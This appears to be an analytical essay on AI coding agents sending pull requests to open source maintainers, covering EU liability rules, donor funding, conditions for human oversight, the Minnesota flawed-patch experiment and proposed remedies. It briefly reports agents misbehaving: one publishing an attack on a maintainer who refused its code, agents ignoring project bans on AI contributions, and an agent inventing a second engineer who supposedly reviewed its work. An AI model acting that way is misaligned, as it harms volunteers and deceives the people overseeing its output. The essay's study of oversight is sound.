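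The transparency rules in Article 50, which took effect in August, may be more useful. If a system is meant to interact directly with people, its developer must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement seems to cover an autonomous agent that argues with a maintainer in a review thread. It may not cover a coding agent designed to talk only to its operator, even if the operator pastes its answers into the thread.

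### Who answers for an agent's submission?

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Responsibility has to fall on its operator, the company that developed the model, the platform, or the person who merged the code.

GitHub's terms have long allowed "machine accounts" for automated work, but a human operator must set up each one, accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for what it does. The operator makes this promise to GitHub, so a maintainer probably can't sue the operator for breaking it. The maintainer can report an account that breaks the rules, and GitHub can suspend it.

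AI companies' terms also put responsibility on their customers. As of 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms made users responsible for both their input and the model's output. Anthropic's commercial terms left customers to judge whether output needed human review before they used or shared it. Both companies offered their services "as is". A maintainer who receives an agent's pull request hasn't signed either contract, so the disclaimers don't bind them and the contracts give them no rights.

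A new EU directive on product liability may sometimes let people claim against the company that made the agent. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including AI systems. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it might help a volunteer whose family photos an agent had destroyed, but it doesn't cover six evenings wasted on bad pull requests. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

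Much like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive excludes open source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but makes a company that builds such software into a product liable for any defect the software causes. Platforms are fairly well protected, since the Act's recitals don't treat hosting a project as putting it on the market.

The legal responsibility of the person who merges code depends on whether the project is commercial. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance assigns responsibility for open source software to whoever controls its development and releases, not to contributors who lack that control. A company that sells its open source product is therefore responsible for any agent-written code it merges, even if the agent was a stranger's. An unpaid maintainer has the same control over the code but isn't covered by the Act.

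In the public incidents, the operator was the obvious person to hold responsible, but often hard to find. MJ Rathbun's operator contacted Scott Shambaugh anonymously, six days after the attack on him. The RubyGems team waited four months for outsiders to connect its flood of packages to OpenAI. A rule that makes operators responsible for their agents would do little for a volunteer who can't identify the operator.

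### What the donors are paying for

The largest joint donation came in March 2026, when Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a total of $12.5 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Two of the foundation's security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money. AWS's share was $2.5 million, all of it for Alpha-Omega.

AWS says the purpose is to help projects handle a surge in vulnerability reports that AI has generated or improved. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* emphasises getting fixes to users and giving maintainers better security tools. Several of the donors sell the models behind the surge. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Stormy Peters of AWS argued that the same models can solve the problem through better tooling and automation. That may well be true, but it also means that part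 of the remedy is using more of the donors' products.

Particle News' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort* reports that GitHub also added $5.5 million to its Secure Open Source Fund, partly as credits for Microsoft's cloud service. GitHub also offers free access to its Copilot coding assistant, for which 280,000 maintainers qualify. These credits and tools can save maintainers money but don't give them an income.

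Smaller donors are more likely to pay maintainers directly. In *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, Miricioiu (2026) announced that Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, had raised its yearly open source budget from $750,000 to $1 million and split the money among maintainers and foundations. Guillermo Rauch, who runs Vercel, lists 35 grants of $1,000 to named maintainers in *OSS Grants* (rauchg, 2025), with the latest round in September 2026.

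| Source of support | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic credits, 2026 | $35 million in credits | Security work, including patching |
| Joint donation from seven AI and cloud organizations, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Handling vulnerability reports, fixes and security tools |
| GitHub's addition to its security fund, 2026 | $5.5 million in money and credits | Project security |
| Sentry, October 2026 | $1 million | Support for maintainers and foundations |
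| Rauch's grants, 2025–2026 | $35,000 | Grants to individual maintainers |

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which is publicly funded, mostly pays for agreed pieces of work on important projects. GitHub, in its 2025 campaign for a European fund, said the agency had invested over €23 million in 60 projects in its first two years, and asked the EU for at least €350 million. The agency's fellowship for maintainers, which began as a pilot in 2025, comes closer to paying for review because it supports selected people to do continuing maintenance instead of commissioning a particular improvement.

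### Does any of it pay for review?

The March donation could help projects deal with security reports. In November, Anthropic knew of no patch for 4,458 of the vulnerabilities it had reported to projects. Divided among those, the $12.5 million would come to about $2,800 each, enough for a few days of a programmer's time. But money alone can't quickly supply people who know each project well enough to fix it. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* quotes a warning that grants by themselves won't relieve the pressure AI tools have put on the people who handle security reports.

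Donors give much less attention to ordinary pull requests. A DataFusion maintainer can't clear 500 open pull requests with a grant for triaging vulnerabilities, unless the grant also frees up somebody's time. Unrestricted grants can pay for review, but they are small. At an assumed $50 an hour, one of Rauch's grants buys 20 hours. At 30 minutes per pull request, that would cover the average increase that Afroz and colleagues found in 2025 for about five months, or the increase on a project as busy as Kibana for less than two days.

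More money might not fix this for hobbyists. Depierre (2026), in *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well*, complains that people who cheer demands for big companies to pay maintainers don't ask whether the money would help. A thousand dollars doesn't give somebody with a full-time job and two children another free evening, and a sum large enough to replace the job would turn the hobby into employment. Some unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's survey wanted to stay that way. Money could still help them if it paid someone they trusted to do the reviewing, though the xz backdoor gave maintainers good reason to be careful about whom they trust.

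The Cyber Resilience Act might eventually bring maintainers money from the companies that use their software. Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which developers, users or others assess an open source project's security. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, argues that these attestations would make due diligence easier for manufacturers and could fund projects long term. Some of the money could go towards reviewing changes if manufacturers paid for the attestations, but if they expected them without paying, volunteers would have more paperwork and no more income. As of September 2026 no such programme existed, and Fermigier still listed who pays maintainers as an open question.

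## Can people oversee AI agents if they never agreed to?

They can, up to a point. Nobody had asked the maintainer of myNetwork, or the student who raised the alarm, to check a British government AI agent's work, yet they kept its malware out. But oversight can work and still be unfair to the people who provide it. Maintainers can oversee the code that agents submit fairly well, but they are badly placed to oversee the agents themselves. Whether it is fair to rely on maintainers depends largely on who relies on them and how easily they could walk away.

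### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can do something that would avert the harm
- epistemic access, or knowing enough to see the risk and choose the right action
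- self-control, which means being able to decide on that action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk

Agreeing to the role isn't one of the conditions for good oversight, so someone who never volunteered could still oversee AI agents well. The conditions are also matters of degree, and how fully each must be met depends on the situation.

Maintainers do best on causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, which only make an overseer seem to be in charge. A maintainer's power to refuse is real, and refusal is the default, because an agent's change stays out of the project unless somebody merges it. Many official overseers lack this advantage. The safety driver in a self-driving car, for example, has to act in time to prevent a crash. But a maintainer can't switch the agent off, and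 Scott Shambaugh's refusal didn't stop MJ Rathbun from publishing an attack on him.

Epistemic access, meaning what an overseer can find out, is more uneven. It doesn't have to be perfect, and the code and a few tests may well be enough to judge a twelve-line bug fix. Judging the agent is harder because a maintainer often can't confirm that there is one, whereas an official overseer could ask the company that deployed the system for its logs.

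Sterz and colleagues say that severe lack of sleep can take away a person's self-control, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They also list exhaustion and time pressure as threats to effective oversight. A volunteer who reviews code after a day at work risks exhaustion, though there is only limited evidence that tired reviewers miss more of agents' bugs. Time pressure is easier to avoid, because a volunteer can usually leave a pull request until the weekend. Lasse Collin might have put off reviews for longer if strangers hadn't kept complaining that he was slow.

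Most maintainers want sound software, which usually leads them to the same decisions as wanting to contain a risky agent would. But Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, such as when a manager must both prevent unfair hiring and recruit the best candidates. A maintainer who badly needs help has a similar conflict when judging a helpful stranger, as does a maintainer who runs the agent they are judging.

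*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, suggests that overseers are more likely to have suitable intentions when their work is motivating and satisfying. A company can redesign an overseer's job with this in mind, but nobody designed the maintainer's review queue, and many of the people facing it took up open source because they enjoyed writing code.

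An AI company shouldn't treat a high merge rate as evidence that its agents behave well, because the maintainers who merged the changes were judging the code and usually had access to nothing else.

### What does publishing code commit a maintainer to?

One argument against relying on maintainers is that they never agreed to act as a safety check on commercial AI systems. They offered to review changes from people who wanted to improve a project. The companies that sell agents and the people who run them benefit from the check, but the maintainers do the work. On this view, nobody should count on maintainers to do it without asking them.

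Rahman and colleagues describe the older arrangement as an implicit social contract. Contributors make their changes reviewable, and reviewers give them scarce attention in return. In their survey, 77.8% of respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These are impressions from a mixed group of reviewers, and the measured increase across popular projects in 2025 was small on average. Even if a reviewer's queue hasn't grown, they can legitimately complain about an unexplained change, because it leaves them doing work that the contract assigns to the contributor.

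The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* state that kernel developers have already consented to receiving "good faith contributions". That would cover a lot of agents' work. Somebody who runs into a bug in SwiftTerm, has an agent fix it and sends in the result is acting in good faith, even if the fix turns out to be poor. Lack of consent is therefore a weak objection to agent-authored pull requests in general, but a much stronger one to using maintainers as a substitute for somebody else's checks.

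Publishing code does partly invite contributions, as defenders of the current arrangement can argue, but a licence that lets people change the code doesn't oblige its author to read their changes. GitHub didn't let projects turn off pull requests until 2026, so for years publishing there meant receiving them. A maintainer who now leaves them on has made more of a choice, but a project that thousands of others depend on can't easily turn them off, because it also needs bug fixes and future maintainers. A project that bans AI contributions has withdrawn the invitation for them, but agents in tests almost always ignored such bans.

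A stronger reply is that any maintainer may stop. This nearly settles the matter for a little-used library, since its author can archive it and few people will notice. With a widely used project like xz, stopping may leave nobody to fix serious flaws, and handing the project to an eager stranger can be worse. Yet curl's team stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month without an emergency, so even maintainers of important software have more freedom to pause than they may feel.

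When ten thousand companies choose to build on a free library, their dependence doesn't create a duty for its maintainer. But it does make stopping harder for a conscientious person, so the maintainers who care most about their users are the least free to leave. A company that relies on maintainers to catch its agents' mistakes has a weak safety plan, because they owe it nothing and could stop at any time.

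The remaining reply, that refusing to merge takes little effort, holds for obvious slop but not for plausible changes, which the maintainer has to read first. DataFusion had 500 open pull requests in mid-October. At an assumed five minutes each, just deciding which to refuse would take more than 40 hours. A wrong refusal can also leave a real fault in a project with many users. These replies are more convincing for small hobby projects than for the projects that other people most need someone to keep checking.

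### The Minnesota patches

The best-known argument about maintainers' consent predates coding agents. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers three flawed patches under false names to test whether reviewers would catch them. They hadn't asked anyone at the project for permission. None of the patches got into the kernel.

IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the resulting paper. According to a statement by its programme committee (IEEE S&P, 2021), reviewers put the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and one briefly raised an ethical concern that nobody followed up. When one of the paper's authors posted the abstract on Twitter that November, other security researchers objected. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of them wrote to the conference chairs that the work appeared to be an experiment on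 open source developers.

The chairs told the authors to consult their university's ethics board, which ruled that the study wasn't human-subjects research and so fell outside its authority. The conference kept the paper. Its programme committee later called it a mistake to seek that ruling after the experiment, and found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. The committee's members never agreed on whether the maintainers counted as human subjects, but they agreed that the study had violated people's autonomy and that its risks weren't justified.

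Some people defended the ethics board. In the comments under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), on the Linux news site LWN, one reader called the comparison with medical experiments manufactured outrage. The reader argued that, by that standard, even an honest patch would be an experiment on humans if somebody later wrote a paper about it. One of the researchers who had complained to the conference replied that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that this study had also deceived them. The reply is more convincing, because the maintainers would have willingly reviewed an honest patch and these patches were designed to exploit that willingness. According to another commenter, one reviewer had even tried to mentor the supposed newcomer.

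In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they didn't ask maintainers for consent because maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout for the patches. That is a real problem for this kind of research, but the conference's committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced results at least as good, with much less potential for harm. Although the researchers hadn't sought consent for the experiment, they wrote in the same letter that they were withholding the flawed patches until the maintainers who had replied to them consented, because publishing the patches would reveal who those maintainers were.

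### Why the kernel reacted so late

The kernel maintainers' strongest response came in April 2021, after the same research group sent five patches from a different project. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) later described these as honest but superfluous and of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, took the patches for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. In *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) announced on 21 April that their department had learned of the study that day and suspended the research.

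Kernel developers then went back over the university's earlier contributions. The project's advisory board thanked 85 people for this work, according to a comment on LWN's report. They reversed 37 of more than 150 patches, according to Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. If each person spent only two hours, three patches that nobody had merged caused 170 hours of work. The researchers withdrew their paper before the conference could vote on whether to retract it.

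Some of the extra work came from the kernel developers' reaction. One LWN reader complained that Kroah-Hartman had dumped this work on other maintainers without consulting the advisory board. Kroah-Hartman had also written that patches from the university's addresses were submitted in bad faith, though most were not. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, conceded in an email of 6 May that the wording should have distinguished deliberate flaws from honest mistakes.

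After somebody has deceived a reviewer once, a clumsy patch from the same source understandably looks like sabotage. Maintainers who receive agents' work face the same confusion. In *An update on the UMN affair*, LWN editor Corbet (2021) drew the broader lesson that maintainers don't have time to review every patch properly, so they have to rely on the trustworthiness of the people who send them. When an agent's operator is unknown, maintainers have very little to base that trust on.

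### Rules for research, and who can say yes

The kernel's guidelines now require researchers to get each developer's explicit agreement for any active research on their behaviour. Researchers may study public records without asking, but the guidelines discourage surveys, which take busy developers' time and give them nothing in return. Useful research can work within these rules. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) describes researchers who sent the kernel fixes for 32 problems their tool had found. Their ethics committee gave them a waiver because they wouldn't deceive anyone.

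It isn't always clear who can consent for a project. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007) notes that a project may have thousands of contributors, and that researchers can't know in advance whose work they will study. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability* (2023) obtained consent from project leaders and asked them to display a notice about the research, but at some projects other maintainers vehemently opposed the notice. A similar disagreement could arise over AI agents, since a lead maintainer who welcomes their contributions may be committing colleagues to review them.

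*We do not appreciate being experimented on* (Feitelson, 2021) surveyed 224 developers and researchers after the dispute. Developers were largely open to experiments on their projects if the researchers were transparent and asked first. The title echoes Kroah-Hartman's complaint to the Minnesota group, which *Experimentation on humans without their consent is unacceptable* (Wheeler, 2021) also quotes.

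IEEE S&P responded by creating an ethics committee that could reject papers regardless of their technical merit. Other security conferences have also tightened their rules, but Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues find in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the four leading ones still have different requirements. When USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that too many rules would lead authors to have a language model write the section for them.

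These rules apply to academics who want to publish. MJ Rathbun's operator also called their project a social experiment, but didn't need anybody's approval to run it. A company that releases an agent to see how many of its pull requests get merged is also doing something close to research on maintainers, but may never submit it to a conference. *Beyond the Repository* advises researchers to treat open source communities as systems "in production" rather than test environments, and AI companies would do well to do the same.

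### Who gets blamed when something gets through?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the blame concentrated on them while the people who had shaped their choices received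 less attention. Elish applies the same idea to the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated plane that crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people.

The idea fits maintainers only partly, because a maintainer controls what goes into the project, while a power plant operator works inside a system that somebody else built. A maintainer who merges an obvious bug without reading the code deserves some criticism. The idea fits better when the danger comes from something the maintainer couldn't see, such as an agent's instructions or a contributor's long-term plan. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible only for what they had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent. Several people can be responsible at once, so an agent's operator who submitted the code unread would usually deserve at least as much blame as the maintainer.

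In practice, the public record tends to make the maintainer look responsible. A project's history shows who merged a change but not who wrote the agent's prompt. The xz history even lists Collin as the source of a suspicious change that Jia Tan may have made under his name. If an agent's flawed fix reached a hospital, the agent's developer could truthfully say that a human had approved it.

In a small example from the Minnesota dispute, a kernel developer recalled in LWN's *Comments on "Looking back at the UMN episode"* (2021) that the researchers had taunted him for missing a bug in their patch, even after he explained why it wasn't a bug. This is one person's account of a private exchange, but if it is accurate, the researchers blamed him for failing a test he hadn't known he was taking.

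Maintainers have more legal protection than Elish's operators had, because open source licences normally disclaim liability. Guilt and public criticism are the larger risks. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which overseers who lacked a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one. This suggests that some people can tell when they were never really in control. But the experiment measured how overseers judged themselves, and strangers reading about an accident may judge them more harshly.

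### Which remedies would help most?

The main proposals address different problems.

| Remedy | What it could improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay reviewers | Gives people who want the work more time for it | Doesn't reveal what an agent is for |
| Make operators identify themselves and answer for their agents | Gives maintainers somebody to question, who can stop the agent | Dishonest operators can lie |
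| Ask before testing agents on maintainers | Makes planned research fairer | Can't prevent accidents |
| Check agents' work before submitting it | Keeps bad work away from volunteers | The checker may want the change accepted |

Paying maintainers improves fairness most when they want to review more but can't afford to. It replaces the assumption that they will review with an agreement they can refuse. Payment does less for hobbyists who have no spare time, and even a paid reviewer can't see what an agent is for. One LWN reader suggested that the Minnesota researchers should compensate the reviewers whose time they had wasted. Charging whoever caused the work is appealing, but somebody would have to decide which contributions were wasteful, and that could take longer than reviewing them.

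Making operators identifiable would help with problems that more reviewing can't solve. In the Minnesota case, the flawed patches came from anonymous email addresses, but once they were linked to the university, its department could suspend the research and apologise. The kernel's advisory board also sent the university a list of demands, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Shambaugh had nobody to send demands to until MJ Rathbun's operator chose to get in touch. But holding an institution responsible can punish people who did nothing wrong, as the ban on the whole university did.

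Operators needn't publish their names. GitHub already requires a person to take responsibility for each automated account, so it could pass on complaints and require someone to answer them. This wouldn't catch a determined liar, but it would help with careless operators, who are probably more common, and give maintainers a way to get a runaway agent stopped.

The simplest remedy for deliberate tests is to get maintainers' consent first, and it's hard to see a good excuse for not doing so. A company could invite maintainers to review agents' pull requests on copies of their projects, pay them, and tell them that some of the changes contain faults. The warning would make reviewers more careful than usual, so the results would somewhat overstate how well they normally catch faults. Accidents like AISI's need better containment instead.

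Checks before submission address the most common problem, which is work nobody has looked at properly. The kernel's guidelines recommend that first-time contributors have somebody else review a patch privately and name the reviewer in it. They require this of anyone told that their patches need more careful review, and the advisory board proposed a similar process for the University of Minnesota. An AI company or an employer could do the same for its own agents' work. The reviewer should be somebody who didn't run the agent, and has to be a real person. In the AISI case, the agent invented a second engineer who claimed to have checked its code.

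Of the four, early checks and identifiable operators look most useful against careless or runaway agents, because they put more of the work on the people who chose to run the agents. Payment should come next for projects that many others rely on, since some bad changes will get past any earlier check. Early checks could be hard on a beginner who has no colleagues to ask. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors who can't find a reviewer should write to the advisory board for help, but a library with one maintainer has no such board.
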